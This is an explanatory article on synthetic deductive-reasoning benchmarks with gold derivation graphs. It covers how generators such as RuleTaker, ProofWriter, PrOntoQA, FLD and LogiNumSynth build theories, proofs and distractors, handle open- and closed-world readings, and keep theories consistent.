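# Synthetic Rule-and-Fact Reasoning Benchmarks with Gold-Standard Derivation Graphs

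## What is a rule-and-fact reasoning problem, and what is a gold derivation graph?

A rule-and-fact reasoning problem is a short text made up of simple facts ("Ana is tall") and if-then rules ("tall people are careful"), followed by a statement that the solver has to judge from the text alone. Researchers use large collections of these problems to test and train language models in deduction. In a synthetic collection, a computer program writes the problems and stores a correct derivation of each answer. The problem's gold derivation graph is this derivation drawn as a graph. "Gold" is the usual machine learning term for a reference answer that graders compare a model's output against. Two widely used collections are RuleTaker and ProofWriter, which the Allen Institute for AI published in 2020.

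The content is deliberately arbitrary. A model may answer a question about the real world by recalling the answer from its training text, as Saparov and He point out in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022), but it can't learn from that text whether an invented Ana is reliable.

### A worked example

The facts and rules of one problem together form its theory. Here is a theory small enough to solve by eye:

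- F1: Ana is tall.
- F2: Ana is patient.
- F3: Ben is patient.
- R1: Tall people are careful.
- R2: Careful and patient people are reliable.
- R3: Patient people are calm.

The query, the statement whose truth is in question, is "Ana is reliable."

Forward chaining is one mechanical way to settle the query. The solver looks for a rule whose conditions all appear among the known statements, adds the rule's conclusion to them, and repeats until no rule yields anything new. R1 applies to anyone tall, and Ana is tall (F1), so the solver adds "Ana is careful". R2 applies to anyone both careful and patient, and Ana is also patient (F2), so the solver adds "Ana is reliable", which shows that the query is true. An exhaustive solver would then use R3 to add "Ana is calm" and "Ben is calm", after which nothing further follows.

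The gold derivation graph keeps only the part of this work that leads to the query. It has six nodes: the facts F1 and F2, the rules R1 and R2, the intermediate conclusion "Ana is careful", and the query itself. Five arrows connect them:

- F1 → R1 → "Ana is careful" → R2 → "Ana is reliable"
- F2 → R2

An arrow into a rule comes from a statement that helps satisfy the rule's conditions, and an arrow out of a rule leads to its conclusion. Statements and rules therefore alternate along any path. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) defines the graph this way and also requires that it contain no cycles, so that no statement supports itself.

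F3 and R3 are distractors, so they do not appear in the graph. Distractors can look relevant. R3 applies to Ana, and "Ana is calm" is a correct conclusion, but it is not used to derive the query. Without distractors, every sentence in the theory would be needed to derive the query, and a model could reach the answer by chaining together whatever it found. Real datasets contain many more distractors than this example. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026), an audit of eight reasoning datasets, found that 85 to 90 percent of the facts in ProofWriter's theories go unused.

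### Inference rules, calculi and depth

The word "rule" has two senses here. R1 is a sentence in one theory and holds only in that problem. An inference rule lets us conclude one statement from others of a certain form, in any problem. The example needs only one inference rule, modus ponens. In the form that Saparov and He use, it lets us conclude g(a) from ∀x (f(x) → g(x)) and f(a), where ∀x means "for every x" and the arrow means "if … then". Substituting "tall" for f, "careful" for g and Ana for a gives the first step of the derivation.

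A step is one application of one inference rule to stated premises, giving one conclusion. The number of steps in an argument depends on the calculus, which is the set of inference rules that a proof may use. Saparov and He note that natural deduction, a standard textbook calculus, splits their modus ponens into two steps. The first goes from "all tall people are careful" to "if Ana is tall, then Ana is careful", and the second concludes "Ana is careful". Applying R2 would take three steps, because natural deduction also requires the solver to derive "Ana is careful and patient" first. The same argument, though no harder, therefore has five steps in natural deduction instead of two.

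Published step counts are ambiguous in this way. In the recorded proofs of FLD×2, a training corpus of deduction problems, moving from a statement about "all" to one about a named individual is a separate step. When Juran and colleagues left those steps out, problems with a stated length of five averaged 4.35 steps.

Depth is the number of levels of inference between the given facts and the query. "Ana is tall" has depth 0 because it is a given fact, "Ana is careful" has depth 1, and "Ana is reliable" has depth 2. Depth equals the number of steps in this example, but the two differ when a proof has parallel lines of reasoning. Suppose the theory replaced F2 with the fact "Ana is old" and the rule "old people are patient". The proof would then take three steps, but its depth would still be 2, because "careful" and "patient" would both be at the first level. When a query has more than one proof,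 RuleTaker's depth label refers to the shallowest one, according to *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020).

### Statements the theory leaves open

A theory entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the theory's facts and rules are true. It contradicts a statement if it entails the statement's negation. If it does neither, the statement is undetermined. Datasets label the three cases "true", "false" and "unknown", or "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral".

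"Ana is reliable" is entailed and "Ana is not reliable" is contradicted. "Ben is careful" is undetermined. The only rule that concludes anything about carefulness is R1, which requires a tall person, and the theory doesn't state that Ben is tall. R1 also doesn't restrict carefulness to tall people, so Ben could be careful without being tall.

The correct answer to a question can depend on whether the solver makes an open-world or a closed-world assumption. Under the open-world assumption, anything the theory neither proves nor refutes is unknown, so it is unknown whether Ben is careful. Under the closed-world assumption, anything that cannot be proved is false, so Ben is not careful. Reiter (1977) set out both assumptions in *On Closed World Data Bases*. For example, an airline's database lists only the flights that exist, so someone who finds no entry for a flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse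 concludes that there is no such flight. This makes it unnecessary to list every flight that does not exist, but, as Reiter stressed, it presumes that the database has no gaps.

The running example has two people and five properties, which make ten possible statements of the form "Ana is calm". Forward chaining proves seven of them. It does not prove that Ben is tall, careful or reliable. These three statements are unknown under the open-world reading and false under the closed-world reading, even though the text of the problem is the same.

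The two readings also differ in which arguments they allow. "Ben is not tall, so Ben is not careful" is a fallacy if R1 means only what it states, but it is legitimate in a closed world. The textbook section *5.7 Complete Knowledge Assumption* (artint.info) explains that a closed world assumes the rules cover every way a statement can be true, which in effect turns "careful if tall" into "careful if and only if tall". This assumption makes conclusions provisional. If the fact "Ben is tall" is added, a closed-world solver has to withdraw its earlier answer that Ben is not careful, while an open-world solver moves from "unknown" to "true" without retracting a conclusion.

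Positive facts and positive if-then rules can never entail a negation, so under the open-world reading the running theory cannot make any positive statement false. It would need a sentence such as "tall people are not clumsy" to do that. Tafjord and colleagues therefore allow negated facts and negated rule conclusions in the open-world version of ProofWriter but not in the closed-world version, where they would be redundant. Closed-world theories use a different kind of negation, which logic programmers call negation as failure. A rule condition such as "not tall" is satisfied when no proof of "tall" exists. In a derivation that relies on this, one starting node represents the absence of a proof and corresponds to no sentence in the text.

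Language models do not switch reliably between the readings, even with instructions. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) posed each of 320 small scenarios under an open-world reading, a closed-world reading and a mixed one, in which only listed properties count as fully recorded. The prompt always stated which reading applied. In one scenario, a service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record confirms that it passed the tests but does not mention approval, so the service is in the same position as Ben. On the 192 scenarios where the right answer depends on the reading, Llama 4 Scout answered all three versions correctly for 18 percent and Llama 4 Maverick for 99 percent, with four other models in between.

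Many of the errors occurred under the mixed reading. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly answered "unknown" for every unlisted property, but it gave the required "false" for listed properties only 62 percent of the time, often answering "unknown" instead. Llama 4 Maverick scored almost perfectly, so the problems themselves are unlikely to be unclear. A second evaluation, *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), found the opposite tendency in three models given a bare prompt. They were more likely to answer "no" when the record was incomplete than to withhold a justified "no" when it was complete. Models therefore don't seem to share a single default that one could correct for.

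Training can also affect whether a model treats unstated facts as false. Juran and colleagues trained models on examples that listed every fact of a small world, and the models then began to answer "contradiction" on another dataset where the right answer was "neutral". Hiding some of the facts in the training examples undid the effect. A model that wrongly answers "false" to a query like "Ben is careful" may therefore be applying the wrong convention for unstated facts rather than making an error in deduction.

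### What the recorded derivation adds

A correct label is weak evidence that a model deduced its answer. Forward chaining gives the correct labels, so a benchmark could score answers without the derivation, but it couldn't distinguish a lucky guess from a deduction. RuleTaker balances its true and false answers, so guessing is right 50 percent of the time. A third label lowers this to a third if the labels are evenly spread.

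A label also gives no hint of where the reasoning went wrong. Suppose one model answers that Ana is reliable because she is patient and patient people are reliable. The label is right, but the theory contains no such rule. Suppose another model correctly derives that Ana is careful, overlooks F2, and answers "unknown". Grading by label gives full marks to the invented rule and none to the half-finished proof. With the gold graph at hand, a grader can see that the invented rule matches nothing in the theory, and that the unfinished proof agrees with the graph up to "Ana is careful" and lacks only the link from F2 to R2. Hence the habit of reporting two figures: answer accuracy, the share of problems with the right final label or value, and proof accuracy, the share on which the written derivation counts as correct under a stated grading rule. (The recorded derivation need not be the only correct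 one, which complicates the second figure.)

Derivations also show which sentences an answer depends on. In the example, deleting F1, F2, R1 or R2 removes the support for "Ana is reliable", while deleting F3 or R3 has no effect. Clark and colleagues ran this test on RoBERTa, an early transformer language model that they had trained on RuleTaker. They took true queries from theories without negation and removed the sentences one at a time. The model correctly kept its answer more than 99 percent of the time when the deleted sentence was irrelevant, but it switched to "false" only 81 percent of the time when the sentence was essential. It therefore still affirmed about one in five conclusions that had lost their support, a failure that its ordinary answer accuracy of about 99 percent did not reveal.

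### From bAbI to ProofWriter

The idea of giving a machine explicit knowledge and having it draw conclusions goes back at least to John McCarthy's Advice Taker proposal of 1959. For systems in that tradition, people had to write the knowledge in a formal notation, which was laborious. The benchmarks described here state the facts and rules in English instead, and they developed from much simpler tests.

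*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced bAbI, a collection of twenty sets of toy problems. Each set was meant to check one skill in isolation, as in software testing, so that a failure would point to a specific weakness. Task 15, "basic deduction", contains problems like this one: sheep are afraid of wolves; Gertrude is a sheep; what is Gertrude afraid of? The answer is a single word, marked right or wrong. The training data also identified the statements relevant to each answer, but not how they combine. In nearly all the other tasks, the rules are unstated. To work out where Mary is after she "went to the hallway", a system has to learn from examples that going to a place puts a person there.

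By 2020, models had little room to improve on single-rule problems. Clark and colleagues cite scores of 100 percent on task 15 and above 97 percent on a later set of one-rule conditionals. Their own RuleTaker also stated its rules explicitly, but it gave each problem its own theory of up to 16 facts and 9 rules, and a query could require a chain of inferences up to depth 5. In one example, "Bob is big" and "big people are rough" imply that Bob is rough, and "all rough people are green" then implies that Bob is green. Because the rules changed from problem to problem, a model could no longer learn one fixed set in training. RoBERTa still reached 99 percent. Clark and colleagues describe such models as limited "soft theorem provers" and leave open whether the models are reasoning.

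In RuleTaker, models predicted only the label. In *PRover*, Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) trained a model to also produce a proof graph by classifying which facts, rules and arrows belonged in it. These graphs had no nodes for intermediate conclusions. For the running example, the graph would be F1 → R1 → R2 with F2 → R2, and a reader would have to work out the conclusion of R1. In ProofWriter, later the same year, the models' task was to write the proof as text, including the intermediate conclusions, so a reader could check each step separately.

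Tafjord and colleagues report that PRover and ProofWriter both gave the right answer 99.3 percent of the time at depth 5, but PRover's proofs were correct in only 65.1 percent of cases and ProofWriter's in 86.4 percent. A proof counted as correct only if its facts, rules and connections exactly matched a recorded proof.

Later benchmarks have kept the format and extended the content. In Liu, Li and colleagues' *LogiNumSynth* (2025), properties have numerical degrees and the rules include arithmetic, so the answer is a number, which is harder to guess than true or false. As in earlier benchmarks, the program builds a graph of facts and rules for every query and adds distractors, and the evaluation, which covers 29 models, reports process accuracy separately from answer accuracy.

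## How does a program generate a problem together with its derivation?

A generator must produce a theory and a matching derivation, and it can start with either one. RuleTaker starts with the theory, generating facts and rules at random and then deriving what follows from them. Most newer generators start with the derivation and then write the facts and rules it needs, which gives the designer more control over the proof. Both kinds of generator work in logical notation and translate the result into English at the end.

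### Sampling a theory and deriving everything from it

Clark and colleagues generate RuleTaker's problems as follows, for a dataset with target depth D:

1. Draw a small vocabulary from fixed pools: two to four names and one to five attributes. For half of the dataset, also draw one to four relations, such as "chases".
2. Write 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules at random from this vocabulary. Give each rule one or two conditions.
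3. Run forward chaining in layers: layer 1 holds the conclusions at depth 1, layer 2 those at depth 2, and so on. Note the proofs of every conclusion.
4. If no conclusion lies at depth D or deeper, or if the theory is inconsistent, discard it and start again.
5. For each depth from 0 to D, take one conclusion as a true query, and negate a conclusion of the same depth to get a false one.
6. Add an equal number of queries about statements that the theory does not prove. Leave half of them as they are, with the closed-world answer "false". Insert a "not" into the other half, which makes the answer "true".
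7. Translate the theory and the queries into English.

Steps 5 and 6 give up to 4(D + 1) queries per theory (24 at D = 5), half true and half false.

The program uses a small vocabulary so that rules form chains more often. Two rules form a chain only if the conclusion of one matches a condition of the other, which is more likely when the same few words recur. The program also gives each conclusion a subject that already appears in the rule's conditions, so it never writes "if someone is tall then Ben is calm".

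This procedure could produce the running example if the program drew the names Ana and Ben and the attributes tall, patient, careful, reliable and calm, and then wrote F1 to F3 and R1 to R3. Layer 1 contains "Ana is careful" (from R1) and "Ana is calm" and "Ben is calm" (both from R3). Layer 2 contains only "Ana is reliable", and layer 3 is empty. The theory is therefore deep enough for a dataset with D = 2, but a program building the D = 3 dataset would discard it. For D = 2, the true queries might be "Ana is tall", "Ben is calm" and "Ana is reliable", and the false ones "Ben is not patient", "Ana is not careful" and "Ana is not reliable". Step 6 requires six more queries, but only three statements are unproven, all about Ben, so the theory has fewer than the maximum of twelve queries.

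"Ana is reliable" became the depth-2 query because it was the only conclusion at that depth, not because it was chosen in advance. If the draw had instead made R1 "Tall people are calm", no one in the theory would be careful, R2 would never apply, and the deepest conclusion would be at depth 1. "Ana is calm" would also have two proofs, one from F1 and one from F2, and exhaustive inference would find both. Tafjord and colleagues reused the RuleTaker datasets for ProofWriter and added new versions of them. They store every proof of every conclusion, and some of their depth-5 queries have more than 3,000 proofs.

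Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, object to this method on two grounds. The designer can't choose the calculus, because an external solver finds the proofs. The designer also can't set the depth of a proof or the number of premises it uses, since both depend on which facts and rules happen to connect. RuleTaker handles the depth problem by generating theories until one is deep enough.

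### Walking through a hierarchy

Saparov and He leave much less to chance in PrOntoQA, a dataset of problems about what kind of thing an individual is. Their program samples a structure in which every path is already a proof, and then picks a path:

1. Draw a chain of three to ten concepts, each a subtype of the next, and attach properties to some of them.
2. Pick a concept on the chain at random and state that some individual belongs to it ("Fae is a cat").
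3. Climb the chain. Each move applies modus ponens once ("Cats are carnivores, so Fae is a carnivore").
4. Stop after the required number of steps, either at a concept or at one of its properties ("Carnivores are not herbivorous, so Fae is not herbivorous").
5. Ask about the last statement or, with probability one half, about its negation.
6. Write out the whole chain as the theory and the climb as the gold derivation.

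The concepts usually have invented names, as in "Wumpuses are impuses". Each concept has only one supertype, so there is exactly one proof, and the designer sets its length directly. The program can also list the sentences in the order the proof uses them, or in reverse, to test whether a model depends on sentence order.

This method produces only a narrow range of problems. Each rule in PrOntoQA's hierarchy has one condition, so every proof is a single chain of steps. PrOntoQA could not contain the running example, because R2 has two conditions.

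### Building backward from the query

The third method allows branches and still fixes the depth in advance. The program starts from the query, invents a rule that would yield it, and then finds support for each of that rule's conditions. In LogiNumSynth, Liu and colleagues do this in seven steps:

1. Draw the entities, attributes and relationships for the problem, and choose one entity and one attribute as the query.
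2. Invent a rule whose conclusion settles the query, with randomly chosen conditions.
3. Take each condition in turn and toss a coin. Either state the condition as a fact, or invent another rule that yields it and treat that rule's conditions in the same way.
4. Override the coin in two cases. At the target depth, always state a fact. For the last condition on any earlier level, always invent a rule, so that at least one branch reaches the target depth.
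5. After every addition, recompute everything that follows from the theory. If the new fact or rule causes a conflict or a circular derivation, draw another.
6. Run the rules forward from the facts to obtain the gold steps and the answer.
7. Add random facts and rules, subject to the same conflict check, until the theory reaches its intended size.

LogiNumSynth uses numerical attributes, but the procedure also works for true-or-false ones. To build the running example, the program picks "Ana is reliable" as the query and 2 as the depth. It then creates R2, a rule for "reliable", and draws two conditions for it, "patient" and "careful". For "Ana is patient", the program randomly chooses a fact and writes F2. "Ana is careful" is the last condition on its level, so it must come from a rule, and the program creates R1. R1's condition, "Ana is tall", is at the target depth, so it becomes a fact,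 F1. This completes the gold derivation, which runs forward from the facts to "Ana is careful" and then to "Ana is reliable". The program then adds F3 and R3 as filler.

*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the backward method to deliberately create problems with several proofs. After building a first chain of reasoning, the program picks an intermediate conclusion and derives it again from new premises. In the running example, it could add the fact "Ana is trained" and the rule "Trained people are careful". There would then be two ways to show that Ana is careful, and so two proofs that she is reliable, both of which use F2 and R2. To avoid accidental extra proofs, Wu and colleagues give each new premise a fresh symbol, such as "trained" here, unless they intend two routes to share it. Their problems have between 2 and 19 derivation paths and an average depth of 6.01.

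LogicGraph's proofs also use more kinds of inference than RuleTaker's. Each expansion uses one of seven standard argument forms, including modus ponens and disjunctive syllogism, which derives "Ana is tall" from "Ana is tall or old" and "Ana is not old".

FLD (Formal Logic Deduction), the generator that Morishita and colleagues proposed in place of RuleTaker's method, lets the user supply the calculus as a file of inference rules. The program grows a proof tree by attaching randomly chosen rules to it. A forward step uses the tree's current conclusion as a premise for a new one, which makes the tree deeper. A backward step gives one of the starting premises a derivation of its own, which adds more starting premises. The designer sets the number of steps of each kind. The tree at first contains only placeholder letters, which the program then replaces with formulas that combine up to three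 basic statements, such as "not A, and B".

By default, FLD uses 13 basic inference rules, the axioms of first-order logic. Morishita and colleagues chose them because Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any valid inference can be broken down into steps that use these rules. The resulting proofs can be long, however, and language models struggle with long proofs. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds common derived rules in FLD's successor, FLD×2, for a total of about 50. One is contraposition, which goes from "if Ana is tall, she is careful" to "if Ana is not careful, she is not tall" in a single step.

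Labels are easy to assign once the proof tree exists. For a "proved" problem, FLD uses the tree's conclusion as the query, and for a "disproved" one it uses the negation of that conclusion. For an "unknown" problem, it deletes some of the starting premises, so the tree no longer proves the conclusion. Without F1, for example, it is unknown whether Ana is reliable.

### What each method leaves to chance

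When a program generates the theory first, the designer controls the theory's size and vocabulary, but the depth, shape and number of proofs depend on chance. The program can also derive everything the theory implies, so it can generate many queries about one theory, at graded proof depths, and identify statements that have no proof.

In the backward method, by contrast, the designer fixes the query, the depth and the number of conditions per rule, but the program records only the proof it planted, and the finished theory may contain others. Suppose the filler for the running example included the rule "Patient people are reliable". With F2, this rule proves the query in one step and makes the planted two-step proof unnecessary. It contradicts nothing, so a check for contradictions would not catch it. (A later section covers how often such shortcuts occur and how they affect the stated depth.)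 LogiNumSynth is partly protected because its answers are numbers. If a second rule assigns a different value to the same attribute, the program rejects it as a conflict, so an accidental second proof survives only if it gives the same number.

### Distractors

RuleTaker doesn't add distractors in a separate step, since most of a random theory is irrelevant to any one query. LogiNumSynth adds random sentences up to a set total. Random distractors force a model to search, but they may be easy to dismiss because they don't have to resemble anything in the proof. Other generators add distractors designed to catch particular mistakes.

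Saparov and He added a distractor to PrOntoQA to block a shortcut they found in an early version of their data, where the property in the query appeared in exactly one rule. If the query was whether Sally the cat is a vertebrate, the text contained either "Every … is a vertebrate" or "Every … is not a vertebrate", and that sentence revealed the answer whichever animal filled the blank. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat-style model, predicted the labels almost perfectly. The distractor gives an unrelated concept the opposite property, as in "Every insect is not a vertebrate", and is inserted at a random place in the text, so a model has to work out which of the two rules applies to Sally.

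In FLD, distractors are similar in logical form to the real premises. For a rule like R2, "careful and patient people are reliable", the program might add "careful and reliable people are patient", which has the same structure with "patient" and "reliable" swapped.

FLD×2 also adds distractors that lack one necessary piece of information. Next to "tall people are careful" it might place "tall and old people are careful", which applies to Ana only if she is also old. If the proof needs "Ana is careful and patient", a distractor might state only that she is careful. Morishita and colleagues introduced these distractors because models trained on complete arguments often drew the conclusion even when a premise was missing.

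Removing distractors also made training less effective. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 47.9 points across 31 benchmarks before any training on logic problems, 52.0 after training on FLD×2, and 50.6 after training on a version without distractors. Of the five design features removed one at a time, distractors caused the largest loss, but reducing the inference rules to two lowered the average almost as much, to 50.7.

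LogicGraph gets distractors from its multiple proofs. In the extended running example, "Ana is tall" is essential to one proof and useless in the other, which relies on "Ana is trained". To give one clean argument, a model has to leave out premises that are relevant to a different one.

### Translating the formulas into English

Most generators use templates, which are sentences with blanks. RuleTaker has three for rules: "If someone is tall then they are careful", "All tall people are careful" and "Tall people are careful". PrOntoQA's grammar is simple enough to run in reverse, so a program can turn a model's written reasoning back into formulas and check it. FLD nests templates inside one another, which multiplies the possible wordings, and fills them with random words, which can produce sentences about a hamburger running or answering. The vocabulary grew from at most 100 words in RuleTaker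 to about 15,000 in FLD and 100,000 in FLD×2.

A model trained only on fixed wording can do poorly when the wording changes. Clark and colleagues asked crowdworkers to paraphrase some of the RuleTaker theories, and a model trained only on template sentences scored 66 percent on the paraphrases, where guessing would score 50. After training on paraphrased theories, the score was 98 percent. The earlier errors apparently came from the unfamiliar wording rather than from chaining the rules.

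A language model can vary the wording more cheaply than crowdworkers can. LogiNumSynth first applies templates (222 for attribute facts alone) and then has Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, rewrite each sentence more fluently. The prompt includes the formula and the template sentence, with an instruction to preserve names, attributes and relationships exactly. Some of the output is still odd, such as "Susana's low attribute is recorded as -8", because the program picks attribute words at random.

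Rewriting can also change the meaning, so that the gold derivation no longer matches the text. In one of the worked examples in LogiNumSynth's prompt, the formula adds 8 to a quantity, the template sentence describes "a subtraction of 8", and the polished sentence restores the addition. Here the rewrite changes the sign and happens to correct an error, but only because the formula was there to compare with. Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues (2025) decided against using a language model to paraphrase problems in *MathGAP*, a generator of arithmetic problems, because they were concerned that it could introduce bias and make the text unfaithful to the problems' formal specification.

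### Checking the result with a solver

RuleTaker needs no separate proof check, since a solver produced the derivations in the first place. LogicGraph does need one because a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, takes part in building the formal version of each problem. It chooses a setting and replaces abstract symbols with meaningful predicates, so that "A1" might become "Emma's PIN is valid". Wu and colleagues then run Prover9, an automatic theorem prover for first-order logic, and keep a problem only if it passes three tests:

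1. **Each step is valid.** The premises of every step entail its conclusion.
2. **The whole derivation connects.** Every intermediate conclusion follows from the given premises and earlier conclusions, and the query follows from the derivation as a whole.
3. **The premises are consistent.** All the premises, across all the proofs, can be true together.

Suppose the language model wrote "cautious" in R1 and "careful" everywhere else. A human reader might not notice, but F1 and R1 would no longer entail "Ana is careful", and the problem would fail the first test.

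Prover9 works on formulas, however, and the language model writes the final English from them. If the model drops a "not" at that step, all three tests still pass. Four of the LogicGraph researchers also judged logical validity and language quality by hand, which can catch such errors in the problems they read.

ProverQA, a benchmark from 2025, also uses a theorem prover to generate and filter its problems. Wu and colleagues report that its problems have an average depth of 4.73, one derivation path each, and three possible labels.

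### Extending the method to arithmetic

In an arithmetic word problem, the text gives quantities and comparisons, and the solver is expected to know how to add and subtract. MathGAP's theories therefore contain no if-then rules, and the arithmetic is in the inference rules of the calculus. One of these rules, for example, derives "Lucy has 27 apples" from "Isabella has 17 apples" and "Lucy has 10 more apples than Isabella".

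The program works backward from the final statement. It samples the form of that statement, picks an inference rule that yields a statement of this form, and adds the rule's premises below it in a tree. It then repeats the process for each premise until the tree reaches the depth or width the user specified. The leaves become the problem text, and the final statement becomes the question. To write the worked solution, the program traverses the tree and lists each step as soon as its premises are available.

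Opedal and colleagues give an example with five sentences. Two are the ones about Isabella and Lucy. In the others, John has 11 apples, Emily has 19, and Lucy has more than Sam by the difference between John's and Emily's counts. The question is how many apples Sam has. The gold solution derives that Lucy has 27 and that John and Emily differ by 8, so Sam has 27 − 8 = 19.

MathGAP describes this tree by four properties that the designer can vary. Its depth is 2. Its width, the number of given statements, is 5. Its shape is nonlinear, meaning that at least one step combines two derived results, here the 27 and the 8. In a linear problem, each step uses at most one derived result, so the solver never has to remember one while working out another. The fourth property is sentence order. Most of the inference rules allow any order, but the transfer rule does not, because "Alice has 5 apples" means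 something different before and after she gives some away.

LogiNumSynth keeps explicit rules and puts the arithmetic into their conclusions. A conclusion can set an attribute to a constant, copy another attribute's value, compute a linear expression k × v + b, or combine two such expressions by taking their maximum, minimum, sum or difference. For example, a rule might be "If one person visits another, the second person's calmness is 3 times the first person's patience minus 9." If Ana visits Ben and her patience is 4, then Ben's calmness is 3 × 4 − 9 = 3. The premises of this step are the rule, the visit and Ana's patience. The visit is the rule's only condition, but Ana's patience is also a premise because the calculation uses its value.

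### Settings a designer can vary

With separate settings, researchers can change one source of difficulty at a time. Liu and colleagues built four datasets of 500 problems each by crossing easy and hard logic with easy and hard arithmetic. Easy logic means depths of 1 to 3 and one condition per rule, and hard logic means depths of 4 to 6 and two or three conditions per rule. Easy arithmetic uses numbers from 1 to 10 and no combined expressions. Hard arithmetic uses numbers from −100 to 100, and every attribute value that a rule assigns requires a calculation. All four datasets have 15 facts and 15 rules per problem, so a drop in accuracy from one to another can't come from a larger theory. A fifth dataset, for the strongest models, has problems of depth 10 with 150 facts and 50 rules each.

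PrOntoQA can also vary the content of its rules by using concepts that are invented, real and correctly arranged, or real but scrambled. Scrambling produces rules such as "All mammals are cats". The proof structure stays the same, so any difference in scores reflects what the model had already learned about the words.

The generators differ most in the following respects:

| Generator | What a proof step can be | Size of proof | Distractors | English |
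|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | applying an if-then rule | depth 0–5 | whatever the query does not need | three rule templates |
| PrOntoQA | modus ponens | 1, 3 or 5 steps | rest of the hierarchy and one opposing rule | simple grammar |
| FLD | 13 basic inference rules | up to 8 steps | premises with parts exchanged | nested templates |
| FLD×2 | about 50 inference rules | up to 8 steps | near misses | more nested templates |
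| LogiNumSynth | applying a rule, with arithmetic | depth 1–10 | random, up to a set total | templates, then a language model |
| LogicGraph | seven argument forms | average depth 6.01 | premises of other proofs | language model |
| MathGAP | arithmetic inference rules | any depth or width | none in the main tests | templates |

### Writing the derivation as text

A language model produces text, so a benchmark that asks for a proof needs a way to write a graph as a line of symbols. Tafjord and colleagues devised one for ProofWriter. In their notation, the gold derivation of "Ana is reliable" looks like this:

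```
# rule2%conc1 & fact2 # rule1%conc2 fact1 ;
with conc1: Ana is reliable. ; conc2: Ana is careful.
```

The symbol "%" joins a rule to its conclusion, and "&" joins two pieces of support. The symbol "#" means "follows from" and takes two items, first a rule with its conclusion and then the support for that rule. The line therefore means that rule 2 yields conclusion 1, with support from fact 2 and from a second derivation, in which rule 1 yields conclusion 2 from fact 1. The line needs no brackets because it uses Polish notation, in which each symbol comes before a fixed number of items.

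The list after "with" states the conclusions, because they do not appear in the theory. Closed-world proofs can also contain labels such as "naf1", which mark a use of negation as failure. If the query is a given fact, the proof is just that fact's label, and if the query has no proof, the correct output is "None".

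## How are the facts and rules kept consistent, and why does it matter?

A program that draws facts and rules at random can produce a theory that contradicts itself. One extra rule is enough to do this to the running example:

- R4: Calm people are not reliable.

F1 and R1 still make Ana careful, and R2 then makes her reliable. But F2 and R3 make her calm, and R4 then makes her not reliable. Every step of both derivations is valid. If the program records the first derivation, the gold label for "Ana is reliable" is "true". A model that finds the second and answers "false" is then marked wrong, even though its proof is valid.

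### Why one contradiction spoils every label

The damage is not limited to Ana's reliability, because in classical logic a contradiction proves every statement. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. Here is a proof that Ben is tall:

1. Ana is reliable (from F1, F2, R1 and R2).
2. So Ana is reliable or Ben is tall, since an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is.
3. Ana is not reliable (from F2, R3 and R4).
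4. So Ben is tall, since line 3 rules out the first part of line 2.

The same four lines prove "Ben is not tall" if it replaces "Ben is tall". The definition of entailment leads to the same result. A theory entails a statement if no situation makes the theory true and the statement false. No situation makes a contradictory theory true, so it entails every statement, and the labels "true", "false" and "unknown" no longer distinguish one query from another. The derivation also loses its meaning, because "Ben is tall" now rests on F1, F2 and all four rules, none of which mentions Ben.

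How visible the problem is depends on the software. Forward chaining has no inference rule for "or", so it would derive both "Ana is reliable" and "Ana is not reliable" but never "Ben is tall", and most other labels would look normal. A full theorem prover would prove any query.

### Safeguards in the generators

A theory with only positive facts and rules can't contradict itself, because all its sentences are true in a world where everyone has every property. Half of RuleTaker's problems contain negation, which makes contradictions possible. In those problems, the program negates each fact, condition or conclusion with probability 0.2. Clark and colleagues discard any theory whose derivations reach a contradiction.

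Negation as failure, under which "not tall" holds when nothing proves "tall", creates a second difficulty. Take these two rules:

- People who are not quiet are loud.
- People who are not loud are quiet.

If the theory says nothing else about whether Ana is loud or quiet, the answer depends on which rule the program tries first. If it starts with the first rule, it finds no proof that Ana is quiet and concludes that she is loud, so the second rule no longer applies to her. If it starts with the second, it concludes that she is quiet. Neither conclusion creates a contradiction, so both pass the check for contradictions.

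Clark and colleagues exclude such loops by requiring every theory to be stratified. A theory is stratified if its properties can be sorted into levels so that each rule's conclusion is at least as high as its ordinary conditions and strictly higher than its negated ones. For example, "Patient people who are not tall are calm" meets this requirement with "tall" on the lower level and "calm" above it. The solver finishes each level before moving up, so it has found everyone who is tall before it checks "not tall". The loop can't be stratified, because its first rule puts "loud" above "quiet" and its second puts "quiet" above "loud". The test depends only on the form of the rules, so it also rejects some harmless theories. If Ana and Ben were both stated to be quiet, the loop would cause no ambiguity, but the theory would still be rejected.

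Some faulty theories got through anyway. Tafjord and colleagues found three faults in RuleTaker's problems with negation:

- **Redundant negation.** Some theories contained negated facts or conclusions, which add nothing in a closed world.
- **Unclear scope.** Some rules had the form "If someone is not blue then Bob is happy." To apply this rule, a solver needs a list of everyone who exists, which the facts don't provide.
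- **Missed loops.** A bug in the stratification check let in a few theories with more than one valid set of answers.

They regenerated the data without these faults. They describe the faults as minor and occasional, so the faults probably had little effect on RuleTaker's published scores.

ProofWriter allows negated facts and conclusions only in its open-world version. R4 therefore can't appear in the closed-world version, and the contradiction about Ana can't arise there. In the open-world version R4 is allowed, but "Ana is not reliable" needs its own proof, like any other statement. Juran and colleagues audited 11,376 true-or-false ProofWriter questions and re-derived the answer to every one.

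LogiNumSynth has no "not", so its contradictions are numerical, as when one rule makes Ben's calmness 3 and another makes it 5. The program's conflict check rules out such pairs, so the query has only one answer. Liu and colleagues also keep synonyms out of each problem's vocabulary. Otherwise "Ben's calmness is 3" and "Ben's serenity is 5" would pass the formal check, although a reader would see a conflict.

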